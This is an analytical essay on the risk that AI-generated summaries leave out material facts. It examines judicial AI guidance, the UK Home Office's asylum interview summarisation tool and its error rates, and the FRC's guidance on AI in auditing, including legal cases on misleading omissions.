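The English judicial guidance lists summarizing large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, and adds that "care needs to be taken to ensure the summary is accurate." That advice doesn't mention completeness, though the guidance warns elsewhere that AI tools can give incomplete information. A stronger safeguard is its separate rule that judges "must always read the underlying documents." The 31 October 2025 version, which the immigration law network EIN reproduces in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, has the same wording on both points. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, refers to the October 2025 guidance as the latest and promises that AI will support judicial decisions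 but not replace them.

A judge who follows the reading rule has a good chance of noticing that a summary left out an alibi. But the guidance doesn't specify whether to read the file or the summary first. A judge who has already read the file can use the summary as a reminder. One who starts with the summary may read the file mainly to confirm it, and may skim the parts it doesn't mention. Judges will also be under pressure not to follow the rule if courts adopt the software to save time, because reading the whole file reduces the time saved.

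The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued a second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the first edition, in 2024, aimed mainly to raise awareness of risks, while the new one encourages judges to use AI within limits. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Judges usually need not disclose that they used AI, just as they would not disclose help from a law clerk or a spelling checker, but courts must be open about which tools they use and how they evaluated them. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer, for *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, that the Council's guidelines shape their judges' approach.

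The comparison with a law clerk is limited for summaries, because a clerk can usually tell a judge why she left out the neighbour's kitchen. A language model can produce a plausible reason on request, but that reason may have nothing to do with why the fact is missing.

Summarizing is hard to regulate because it can look like clerical work. Guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted in September 2026 show the difficulty. They stress that judging must remain a human responsibility, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) that Quebec judges may use AI to locate information in a specified set of sources, but not to characterize or analyse facts or to assess evidence. *Summarize This?* (2026), by the legal ethics columnist Amy Salyzyn,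 responds to one feature of the guidelines.

Software that finds where a case file mentions a kitchen is plainly locating information. To summarize a neighbour's statement, it has to select facts, perhaps six out of ten, and whether the judge learns of an alibi depends on the selection. On a strict reading of the Quebec rules, that selection is already analysis of the facts, even though a summary seems as harmless a request as a search.

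### Whether legal summaries cover the arguments

Most research on legal summaries has used published court opinions, which are easier to obtain than case files. Elaraby and Litman's *ARC* (2025) measures how much of an opinion's argument a summary preserves. The method checks whether the summary includes the facts that make up each part of the argument: the issue the court had to decide, its reasons and its conclusion. It also distinguishes facts the summary omits from facts it gets wrong.

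None of the models covered all the important arguments, either in Canadian court opinions or in a comparison set of scientific articles. Larger models generally did better. Opinions were harder than articles, apparently because their important arguments are spread thinly through a long text. Elaraby and Litman conclude that, beyond hallucination, the main challenge is covering the content that matters. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) cites their work as evidence that gaps in coverage can be larger than problems with faithfulness.

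Two automated judges produced the scores, and they gave slightly different values but ranked the models consistently. Checking a summary for a listed fact is easier than noticing unprompted that a fact is missing, so the method avoids some of the weakness of LLM judges.

A lawyer who relies on a summary that omits one of the court's reasons might cite the case for something it does not support, but the opinion is public, so the other side can point out the mistake. The judge who wrote the opinion has also already decided which facts matter. Nobody has gone through a police file and done this for the defence, and the fact that clears the accused may be in a text message that no one thought worth describing.

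## Summaries of asylum interviews

Most of the evidence in an asylum claim may be the claimant's answers in a single interview, because people who flee a country rarely bring papers that prove why they left. A caseworker at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reads the transcript and decides whether the claimant is a refugee. Since April 2026, caseworkers have also had a summary of the transcript written by a language model.

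### What a caseworker has to decide

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from March 2026, sets out the law. Refugees have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and cannot live safely in any part of their own country. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the caseworker decides this in two stages:

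1. Is it more likely than not that the claimant has a characteristic of this kind and fears persecution because of it?
2. Is there a reasonable likelihood that the claimant would face persecution on return, without protection?

The first stage depends largely on whether the caseworker believes the claimant. The second has a lower standard of proof and requires the caseworker to compare the claimant's account with what the Home Office knows about the country. In 2000, the Court of Appeal judge Stephen Sedley held that the decision-maker must give due weight to "everything capable of having a bearing" on the claim, so the range of material facts is very wide.

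An invented claimant shows how little it takes to change the picture. He says he fled because of his work for an opposition party.

| What he said in the interview | What a summary might say | Possible effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Police held him twice, in March and "maybe after New Year, I lost track" | He dated the two detentions to March and after New Year | His written statement puts the second one in December, so he seems to contradict himself |
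| A cousin in the capital could put him up, but her husband is a police officer | A cousin in the capital could put him up | He seems able to live safely elsewhere in the country |
| He never spoke at rallies, but he kept the list of members | He was a party member who never spoke at rallies | The police seem to have little reason to look for him |

Every entry in the middle column is true to the interview. But the first omits a hesitation that explains an inconsistency, and the other two omit the half of each answer that helps the applicant.

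The caseworker may not have conducted the interview and may have to judge the claimant's truthfulness from a transcript. In the Aston experiments on police interviews, a suspect seemed less truthful when judged from a transcript. The Home Office also keeps the audio, and claimants and their lawyers can obtain the transcript and the recording.

### The summarization tool

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which became operational on 27 April 2026, extracts information from a transcript into a short document meant to help caseworkers get to know a case, or return to it, more quickly. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarizes official information about countries. The Home Office gave it to all caseworkers in July 2025.

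The Home Office has not publicly named the model. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published in October 2026, both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The department has refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model, so outsiders cannot check whether the model is told to include dates, doubts or reasons why a claimant could not move to another city.

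The tool is appealing because the backlog is large. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases, covering 80,841 people, were waiting for a first decision.

### The 2024 pilot

Most public information about the tool's performance comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The department ran two eight-week pilots in the same two decision-making units.

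| | May to June 2024 | September to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 | 45 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 | 15 |
| Replies to the survey of users | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%) |

Across both phases, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95. Those with the tool spent on average 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

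Caseworkers logged the times themselves. The Home Office chose the two units because they were available, and its evaluation doesn't mention assigning caseworkers to the groups at random. The Home Office reported that the two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim for the policy search tool, but didn't report this for the interview tool. Some of the 23 minutes could therefore be due to easier cases or faster readers.

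Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

Of those who replied to the survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% said they would go on using the tool. But only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in the information it provided.

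The Home Office left out the second survey because so few people replied, so all four percentages come from 26 people. Eleven of them thought the amount of information was right, and six lacked full confidence. Even if the 26 were a random sample of future users, the true share satisfied with the amount could plausibly range from about 26% to 61%. The published result doesn't show whether the other 15 wanted more information or less. The six people's doubts are notable despite their small number, because a specialist had already approved every summary they had seen.

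### A finding about screened summaries

The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Its reviewers used Calibre, the department's normal quality assurance system, to check a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both and attributed none of the faulty decisions to the tool.

This result applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check. Suppose reviewers normally find fault with 10% of decisions, but with 40% of those made using a bad summary. If 9% of summaries are bad and all of them reach caseworkers, 1,000 cases will produce 127 faulty decisions instead of 100. A pilot that removes the bad summaries first will show 100 faulty decisions per 1,000 cases in each group, and therefore no effect, no matter how much harm a bad summary can do.

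The Home Office was right to screen the summaries, because the claims were real and a wrong refusal could send someone back to be tortured. It could still have tested the rejected summaries by having other caseworkers use them to make trial decisions on closed cases. Without a test like this, the pilot can support a rollout only if specialists check every summary.

The 9% figure is also hard to interpret because it combines false statements with missing ones. If each logged case had one summary, the specialists removed about 30, but the public can't tell how many of those contained falsehoods and how many had gaps. The difference matters because caseworkers, like doctors checking a scribe's draft, probably find gaps harder to catch. The total could also be too low, since reviewers in other fields often miss omissions and the Home Office hasn't explained how its specialists looked for them.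 The legal opinion calls 9% "worryingly high" but usually describes it as a rate of inaccuracy, which obscures the difference between falsehoods and gaps.

Reviewing a sample of decisions is also a weak way to find omissions. The legal opinion goes a little too far in describing the Calibre check as a comparison of outcomes, since the Home Office describes it as a quality assessment. But even in a quality assessment, a reviewer who reads a well-argued refusal will find nothing wrong with it unless they also know what the claimant said about the member list. A minister later told Parliament that the department's quality framework includes a check on whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. An interview transcript is a single document, and a caseworker can consider it and still miss one answer on page 37.

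The Home Office interviewed 11 users to find out whether they relied too heavily on the tool. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. They may have been right, but a caseworker who didn't notice that a summary had left out a fact couldn't report that the omission had affected a decision.

The summaries also gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out of the pilot to keep the software simpler, and some users said this limited the time they saved. With a page number beside "a cousin in the capital could put him up", a caseworker could turn to the passage and find the policeman in the next line. References would make false or distorted statements much easier to catch, but they wouldn't help a caseworker find an answer the summary omits, because there would be no sentence to attach a reference to.

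### "Required to read all evidence"

In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, did not describe any screening of summaries in his written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). He said that the summary tool was an aid that could not decide a claim, and that caseworkers "are required to read all evidence" before deciding one.

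If caseworkers obey that rule, a gap in the summary should do little harm, since they will find the missing answer in the transcript. But in the legal opinion, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argue that a caseworker who must check the summary against the whole transcript gains almost nothing from having it. They suspect that caseworkers will rely on the summaries to a material extent, because otherwise the tool would have little point. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved were time spent reviewing the transcript, and argues that the tool therefore saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

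A summary could save caseworkers time even if they still read the whole transcript. A caseworker may read it in full, put the case aside and need to reread it before writing the decision. The summary could replace some of that second reading without changing the first, and users in the pilot described it as a refresher. It might also make the first reading faster, as a good introduction does. The evaluation doesn't divide the 23 minutes between first readings, later readings and skipped pages, although these have very different implications for the claimant. Software that recorded which pages a caseworker opened, and for how long, could help to separate them.

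Caseworkers' working conditions give some reason for concern. EIN reports that inspectors found managers concentrated on productivity and that quality assurance was limited. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 asylum decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after only about 11 months in the job. An inexperienced caseworker who has a target to meet and a summary on the screen has a strong incentive to skim.

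*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by an Open Rights Group campaigner and a researcher at SOAS University of London, states that the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to check the tool's output against its source. A caseworker could therefore read the transcript, write the decision from the summary a few days later, and still comply with the rule to read everything.

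### Counting the material facts

The legal opinion proposes judging the tools by how far they correctly identify and summarize the material facts and how far they disregard them, because the caseworker's job is to assess those facts. As far as its authors know, nobody has evaluated the tools this way.

The measure is essentially recall of material facts. Someone who understands asylum law would have to list those facts from the transcript before seeing the summary. For the invented claimant, the list would include his uncertainty about the date, the cousin's husband and the member list, and the summary would score zero out of three. Making these lists would take far more work than sampling decisions, and two experts might list different facts, particularly when the law counts any fact that could bear on the claim. But the work could start with a few dozen transcripts, and even a disputed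 list would reveal more about omissions than the 9% does.

The barristers also argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary that omits relevant evidence may fail to take that evidence into account, which is a ground for a court to overturn the decision. They consider that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the result. Open Rights Group, which commissioned the opinion, campaigns against the tools, and no court has endorsed the opinion's conclusions. But the argument about missing evidence rests on ordinary principles of public law and would apply equally if a person had written the summary.

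Claimants are the most likely to notice an omission, but they don't see the summaries. In August 2026, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI. Showing each claimant the summary before the decision would take time, and many claimants would need a translation or a lawyer's help to read it. Some would probably object to every detail left out. The department could limit the burden by asking claimants only whether the summary leaves out anything important to their claim.

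The opinion suggests an alternative: software that indexes the transcript, showing a caseworker, for example, that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 concern torture. An index can also omit relevant paragraphs, and a caseworker who trusts it might never read them. But it directs the caseworker to the claimant's own words, where "but her husband is a police officer" still follows the offer of a bed. Labelling every paragraph instead of selecting some would leave nothing out, although a wrong label could still mislead.

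### Checks after the rollout

When the tool went live, Norris told MPs that the department was still setting out how to evaluate it. Disclosures obtained by Open Rights Group and others show that specialists in the department then checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 of them (22%) failed. The specialists gave 56 failed or doubtful summaries a second review, in which 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203.

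Open Rights Group, as quoted in EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the specialists applied a different test. Illingworth quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if the specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. One of the form's three other criteria, relevance, concerns whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

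In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. After the rollout, it counts towards failure only if so much is missing that a caseworker can't tell what the case is about. A summary that left out the nature of the claim would presumably fail. One that mentioned the cousin but not her husband would still give a caseworker a good idea of the case, and could pass. The 22% may therefore exclude many of the most important omissions. The specialists have already scored all 203 summaries for relevance, so publishing those scores would be an easy first step towards measuring these omissions.

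The number of summaries the department has produced is not public. Open Rights Group estimates that the department handled about 70,000 cases in the four months. If that is right and each case had a summary, specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. Their sample of 203 is enough to estimate the failure rate if they chose it at random, and the true rate would then probably lie between 17% and 28%. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary and stopped the bad ones, but now almost all summaries go to caseworkers unchecked. On the same assumptions about the number of summaries, a failure rate of 15% would mean that more than 10,000 unfit summaries reached caseworkers.

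Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox. According to Illingworth, it received seven reports in four months. Caseworkers may notice faults but not bother to report them, or just correct them from the transcript. They may also miss the faults, and the number of reports isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

The promised gain in speed is hard to see in the department's overall figures. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staff turnover or a different mix of cases could explain both changes, so these figures don't show that the tool slows anyone down. The promised gain of 23 minutes is also very small compared with the months a case can spend waiting.

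An appeal offers some protection, but more against inventions than omissions. The Law Platform describes an appeal by a Moroccan woman whose refusal letter relied on a Home Office country policy note dated July 2021. The judge found that the note did not exist and questioned whether the department had used AI. That case did not concern an interview summary. A lawyer can discover that a cited document does not exist by looking for it, but to show that a caseworker overlooked an answer because a summary left it out, the lawyer would have to know that the summary existed and obtain it.

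The department told Open Rights Group that it has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are still in early deployment. But the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may inspect them, and has asked the group for more information while drawing up next year's topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector would not confirm the topics under consideration. A Home Office spokesperson said that caseworkers use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

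## Board minutes and the true and fair view in auditing

Auditors have a formal test of whether accurate statements add up to a fair account, which the Home Office's checks on asylum summaries lack. A company's directors prepare its annual accounts, and an independent auditor examines them and gives an opinion for the people who rely on them, mainly investors and lenders. In the UK, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view" of the company's finances, but doesn't promise that every figure is correct. An older American auditing standard, reproduced by the federal audit office GAO, similarly describes an opinion on how fairly the accounts present the company's position.

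Directors face the same test. Section 393 of the Companies Act 2006 forbids them to approve accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view, as the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), explains in *True and Fair* (2011). According to the FRC's *True and Fair Concept*, neither directors nor auditors can conclude that accounts are true and fair solely because they comply with accounting standards. The FRC (2014) later reaffirmed the true and fair requirement. *U.K. Auditor Watchdog Affirms That True and Fair Financial Statement Overrides IFRS* (2014) reports that if an accounting policy would not give a true and fair view, the law requires a more appropriate one, even if that means departing from a standard.

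### How accountants define a faithful account

The IFRS Foundation's Conceptual Framework sets out the ideas behind international accounting standards. It treats information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring" it could reasonably affect the decisions that investors, lenders and other creditors make on the basis of the accounts. The word "obscuring" extends the test to facts that are present but hard to find. The Framework sets no general monetary threshold, because an item can be material by its nature as well as its size. For a large company, a £50,000 payment to a stationery supplier might be trivial, but the same payment made secretly to a director might be material.

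Financial information must also faithfully represent what it describes. A perfectly faithful representation would have three qualities, though the Framework states that perfection is rarely achievable.

| Quality | Meaning | Typical fault in an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Includes everything a user needs to understand the matter, with any necessary explanation | Omission |
| Neutral | Has no slant or emphasis that would make readers more or less favourable | Distortion |
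| Free from error | Has no errors or omissions in the description, and none in the process that produced it | Hallucination |

A figure can be free from error without being exact. A company can faithfully report that it expects to lose £4 million in a lawsuit if it calls the figure an estimate, explains how uncertain it is and used a proper method to reach it. A summary that keeps the £4 million but leaves out the explanation is a less faithful account of the lawsuit, even though the number is right.

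The IFRS Foundation also recommends that accountants first identify something users of the accounts might need to know about, then decide what kind of information about it would be most relevant, and only then ask whether that information is available and can represent it faithfully. People who test AI summaries for hallucinations start with the sentences the software wrote rather than with what readers need to know.

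Completeness has limits in accounting too. The Framework recognizes that producing information costs money and that no set of accounts can include everything every user would find relevant. But it doesn't treat complexity as a reason to leave a matter out, because the accounts, though perhaps easier to understand, would be incomplete and possibly misleading.

### The footnote that eight accountants defended

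Judge Friendly's opinion in *United States v. Simon* (1969) shows that accounts can follow professional practice and still mislead. Three accountants had audited Continental Vending Machine Corporation. By the end of its 1962 financial year, Continental had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate called Valley. Continental's president, Harold Roth, also ran Valley, and most of the debt arose because he was using the two companies to finance his stock market dealings. Shortly before the auditors signed, they learned that Valley could not repay. Roth and his family then put up securities as collateral, and Note 2 to the accounts described the arrangement.

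At the trial, prosecutors set out what they thought the note should have disclosed.

| Subject | Note 2 as printed | The prosecution's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the money | Valley, an affiliate in which Roth was an officer, director and stockholder | Valley had lent about the same amount to Roth, who could not repay it |
| Amount at risk | The loan, minus what Continental owed Valley | $3.9 million by February 1963, with nothing to subtract |
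| Collateral | "Certain marketable securities" | About 80% were Continental's own shares and convertible debentures |
| Value of the collateral | More than the net amount owed | $2,978,000 |

Note 2 was not entirely accurate. Continental owed Valley about $1 million on notes, but Valley had pledged those notes to two banks, so Continental could not subtract that amount from the loan. The collateral just covered the debt with the subtraction but fell about $900,000 short without it.

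The other faults were mostly omissions. The omission about the collateral was especially serious because, if Continental failed, its own shares would lose their value just when it needed to sell them. Continental mailed its annual report on 20 February 1963, and five days later the collateral was worth $395,000.

The defence called eight leading accountants, who testified that apart from the subtraction, Note 2 was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles. They said those principles did not require the auditors to describe the collateral, although three would have preferred it with hindsight. Seven thought it would have been inappropriate to mention Roth's borrowing, because a balance sheet describes the company under audit and not what a borrower does with its money.

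The auditors wanted the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair by accounting principles, but he refused. He told the jurors that the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position, and that compliance with professional standards was persuasive but not necessarily conclusive evidence. The appeal court agreed and upheld the convictions. Friendly reasoned that accounting principles cover the usual case, where an accountant has no reason to doubt that honest people are running the company, but these auditors knew there was reason for doubt.

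The ruling is narrow. The experts had relied on professional judgment and could not point to a specific rule that permitted the silence, so a defendant with such a rule might have a stronger defense. The government also had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were misleading and intended them to be. An auditor who innocently relied on a defective AI summary would not be guilty of this crime, though the accounts could still fail to give a true and fair view.

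The expert evidence also raises a problem for testing a summary against a list of necessary facts. If these eight experts had drawn up a general list for notes about loans to affiliates, most of them would have left out the fact that Friendly considered most important. That fact became essential only because of what else was going on at Continental.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, like the land seller's statement about the new streets, from pure omissions. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing on the matter and the circumstances give the silence no special significance.

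A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

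Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements about material facts, as well as omissions that make "statements made" misleading. Moab argued that a separate regulation required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind. The Court unanimously held that breaking a duty to disclose is not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), and that the investor must identify a statement the omission made misleading. The Court contrasted the rule with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which creates liability for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce the disclosure duty.

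So the same omission can be lawful under one rule and violate another. Much depends on what the document was supposed to contain, which is often unclear with AI output. A "contract summary" that gives the price but leaves out a large penalty clause is a half-truth. A list of the leases in a contract implies nothing about penalties, so leaving them out is a pure omission, unless the reader believes the software looked for penalties and found none.

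### Five faults and three risks

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the central technical teams that build AI tools at audit firms, deals with both situations. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, calls the guidance a world first for an audit regulator.

The FRC lists five faults in the output of language models. A furniture maker's board might discuss a supplier's £4 million claim against the company, and the minutes might record that the company's lawyers expect it to lose but think the final sum could be lower.

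| Fault | What the FRC means by it | Example in a summary of these minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made the information up | The board agreed to pay the supplier £4 million |
| Omission | Information that should be there is absent | No mention of the claim |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | Lawyers think the supplier could receive less than it has claimed |
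| Faulty reasoning | An argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The sum is uncertain, so the accounts can ignore the claim |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or departs from earlier output for no reason | £4 million on one page and £400,000 on another |

The distorted sentence is true, but it makes a probable defeat sound like good news.

Some of the causes are practical. If a firm sets a low limit on the length of a model's output, the model may have to leave out key facts from a long document. In a system that works through many steps, information can also change gradually as it passes between components, even if each one works properly. The FRC adds that such a system may repeatedly compress the user's original request to save space, until its later instructions no longer match what the user wanted. The final summary might then accurately answer a different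 question from the one the user asked.

The FRC describes three risks to audit quality, and only one of them is faulty output. An auditor can also misuse correct output. Finally, a firm's methodology, the procedures it tells its auditors to follow, can fail to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and everyone uses it as instructed. For example, software might examine every transaction in a year but provide only weak evidence about each one. If the methodology equated this with an auditor's close inspection, the firm would overestimate how much it had established.

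The FRC's warning about vague instructions belongs under faulty output. If an auditor asks a model to summarize a complex document without further guidance, the model may compress every part by about the same amount, although some parts matter much more to the audit. Suppose the furniture maker's minutes for the year run to 60 pages of 500 words, and the model cuts them to three pages. Half a page on the supplier's claim, or 250 words, would shrink to about 12: "The board discussed a claim by a supplier and agreed to review it." This summary mentions the claim but omits the £4 million, the lawyers' opinion and anything else that would give an auditor reason to investigate.

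### Correct lease summaries in the wrong hands

To illustrate misuse, the FRC describes a tool that checks whether contracts contain leases and summarizes the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes its output for a complete summary of the contracts and does not look further for other obligations. Some of those might require a provision, an amount a company recognizes in its accounts for a liability of uncertain size or timing.

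Suppose the furniture maker has a contract to use a warehouse for ten years at £200,000 a year. A later clause requires the company to pay for cleaning up a chemical spill it has already caused there. The tool reports the ten years and the £200,000. Its precision is 100%, and so is its recall, because its task was to extract lease terms and it found them all. But an auditor who assumes the contract contains nothing else will not ask whether the accounts include the cost of the clean-up.

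A more accurate tool would not help this auditor, because the same words are adequate under the title "Leases in this contract" but seriously incomplete under "Contract summary". The FRC's remedies include training staff on the scope of the output, having colleagues review how the team used it, and building the tool to explain its results and cite the information it considered. Those citations would point only to the lease clause, so a line at the top of the output listing what the tool did not look for would probably be more useful.

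Daniel Clark, chair of ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW that misuse was a particularly tricky risk because staff need training in judgment and scepticism as well as in the software. He was disappointed that the FRC had "buried" automation bias in a single paragraph. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust what a machine produces. The FRC's guidance mentions it in several other places, but mostly just to tell auditors to be aware of it.

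The FRC used an AI tool to convert the guidance into a web page. It warns at the top that nobody has checked the conversion, that "errors or omissions may exist" and that the PDF is the official version. Readers who see the warning know how far to rely on the page, but someone who arrives halfway down from a search engine may miss it.

### Following the board minutes through the tool

Near the end of the guidance, the FRC works through a hypothetical tool that summarizes board minutes. Auditors often read minutes as part of their risk assessment, in which they work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The tool is supposed to direct their attention to the most relevant passages and perhaps reveal something they would have missed. It works like this:

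1. Software divides the minutes into segments and gives each one a fixed identifier.
2. A language model summarizes each meeting separately.
3. The model goes through all the minutes together, looking for themes that emerge only over the whole period.
4. The model combines the results of the previous two steps into a final summary, with a citation for each part.
5. The auditor reads the minutes and checks the summary against them for accuracy and completeness.
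6. The auditor looks more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what they knew about the company or affects the risk assessment.
7. The auditor records on the audit file that they used the tool, and how its output informed their further work and conclusions.

The third step deals with an omission that a meeting-by-meeting summary can't avoid. Suppose that in February the furniture maker's board asks suppliers for more time to pay, in June it postpones a dividend, and in October it persuades its bank to relax the terms of a loan. A fair summary of any one meeting might treat its decision as routine. Together, the decisions suggest that the company is running out of cash, which an auditor needs to know.

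Specialists at the firm write the instructions in advance, and auditors must use them unless the central team agrees to a change. The instructions list the kinds of matter that an auditor may need, which should prevent the model from compressing everything equally. They also tell the model to follow the headings in the minutes, to include a matter if it is unsure of its relevance, to include only statements that summarize something in the minutes, and to cite the segment it used. The last two rules mainly protect against hallucination. Including doubtful matters is the most direct protection against omission, but it makes the summary longer, and an auditor gains little from a summary nearly as long as the minutes. Following the headings makes the model less likely to omit a whole item, but it could still leave out a remark under "any other business", even if that remark is the most important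 sentence of the year.

The FRC expects dividing the work into steps to reduce omissions because the model has less to do at once. But the final summary draws on the two earlier results, so a fact missing from both is unlikely to reappear. The FRC also advises firms to remove unnecessary steps because each one can introduce distortion.

The fifth step is the main safeguard, and the FRC gives a reason for it that the Home Office never gave for its similar rule. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system might be reliable enough for auditors to skip the minutes. It was significantly uncertain whether current models could be that consistent, and decided that having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain enough confidence. The firm also accepts more faults from the tool than it would if nobody read the original minutes.

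The sixth step has auditors look more closely when something in the summary is surprising or important, so a passage that the summary leaves out gets only the ordinary reading. As with a judge who starts from the summary, the auditor may read such passages quickly. A firm could reduce this risk by having auditors mark the important passages in the minutes before they open the summary, but they would then lose some of the focus that the tool was supposed to provide.

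Even a perfect summary would cover only what the company secretary wrote down, and Roth's borrowing from Valley might never have come up at a board meeting. The FRC says the main risk of misuse is that auditors will treat the output as a complete summary of the company's activities during the period and do too little other work to assess risk.

### Certification for a particular use

Before auditors use a tool, their firm usually certifies it, which means checking that it works as intended. Under the FRC's guidance, a firm certifies an AI tool for a particular use rather than in general. This is similar to Parker's argument that a scientific model is adequate only for a type of use. A firm can do fewer certifications by defining the use broadly, but each will need more work.

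The firm examines the tool's instructions, information sources and design as far as it can. It usually can't inspect the data an outside company used to train the language model, so testing the output matters more. Tests may include ordinary cases, unusual ones, a deliberately varied set and cases aimed at known weaknesses. For the board-minutes tool, the hypothetical firm uses minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the instructions when early tests reveal faults. The firm may recertify the tool if someone updates it, its performance causes concern, auditing standards change or auditors want to use it for something materially different.

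A second example in the guidance shows why it matters how an output is used. In it, a tool chooses which sales contracts an auditor should test for errors in reported revenue. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as a right to a refund, and evaluates the less obvious ones. The software then adds up a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests those above a threshold.

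Suppose a refund right adds 3 points to a contract's score, being long adds 2, and the threshold for testing is 4. A long contract with a refund right scores 5, so the auditor will test it. But if the contract calls the refund "a credit for returned goods" and the model doesn't recognize it, the contract scores 2 and the auditor never reads it.

| | Board-minutes tool | Contract-selection tool |
|---|---|---|
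| What the auditor receives | A summary with citations | A list of contracts to test |
| Effect of an omission | The summary may lack a warning sign | A risky contract may go untested |
| Does a person read the rest? | Yes, the auditor reads all the minutes | Not by default |
| What certification has to establish | The tool is good enough to assist a reader | The tool is good enough to decide what nobody will read |

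A model that is good enough for the first tool may therefore not be good enough for the second. The hypothetical firm tests the contract tool on contracts that use different terminology, and on ambiguous ones to see whether the tool refers them to a person. The firm can also lower the threshold, which raises recall but leaves more contracts to test. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs that the tool is misclassifying contracts, but its example does not include routine sampling of the contracts the tool rejects. The elusion test, which lawyers use to check discarded documents, would fit here.

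The argument for tolerating some omissions is stronger in auditing than in criminal disclosure. An audit provides reasonable assurance, not certainty, and the FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the new procedure still lowers the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. An auditor who tests 40 of 2,000 contracts at random has a 2% chance of including any particular one, and even a mediocre selection tool should do better. But this comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because auditors often choose contracts by risk already.

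Certification by use may be hard for small firms. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, told ICAEW that small firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes and depend heavily on outside suppliers. Clark added that most AI in auditing comes as a feature of an existing product, and that he would have liked more advice on dealing with vendors. A supplier can test its product on typical minutes, but it doesn't know whether the auditors at a particular firm will read the originals.

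### Firms counted users

In June 2025, the FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audit and a review of how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify new technology. The *Thematic Review* (2025) covers automated tools that auditors use to assess risk or gather evidence, many of which don't use AI.

All six firms had some process for testing tools before release, though some were immature and lacked written policies. Only two firms stated a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in their certification templates, while others said they put this information in training and guidance. An auditor could therefore have an approved tool without seeing in the approval that it finds only leases.

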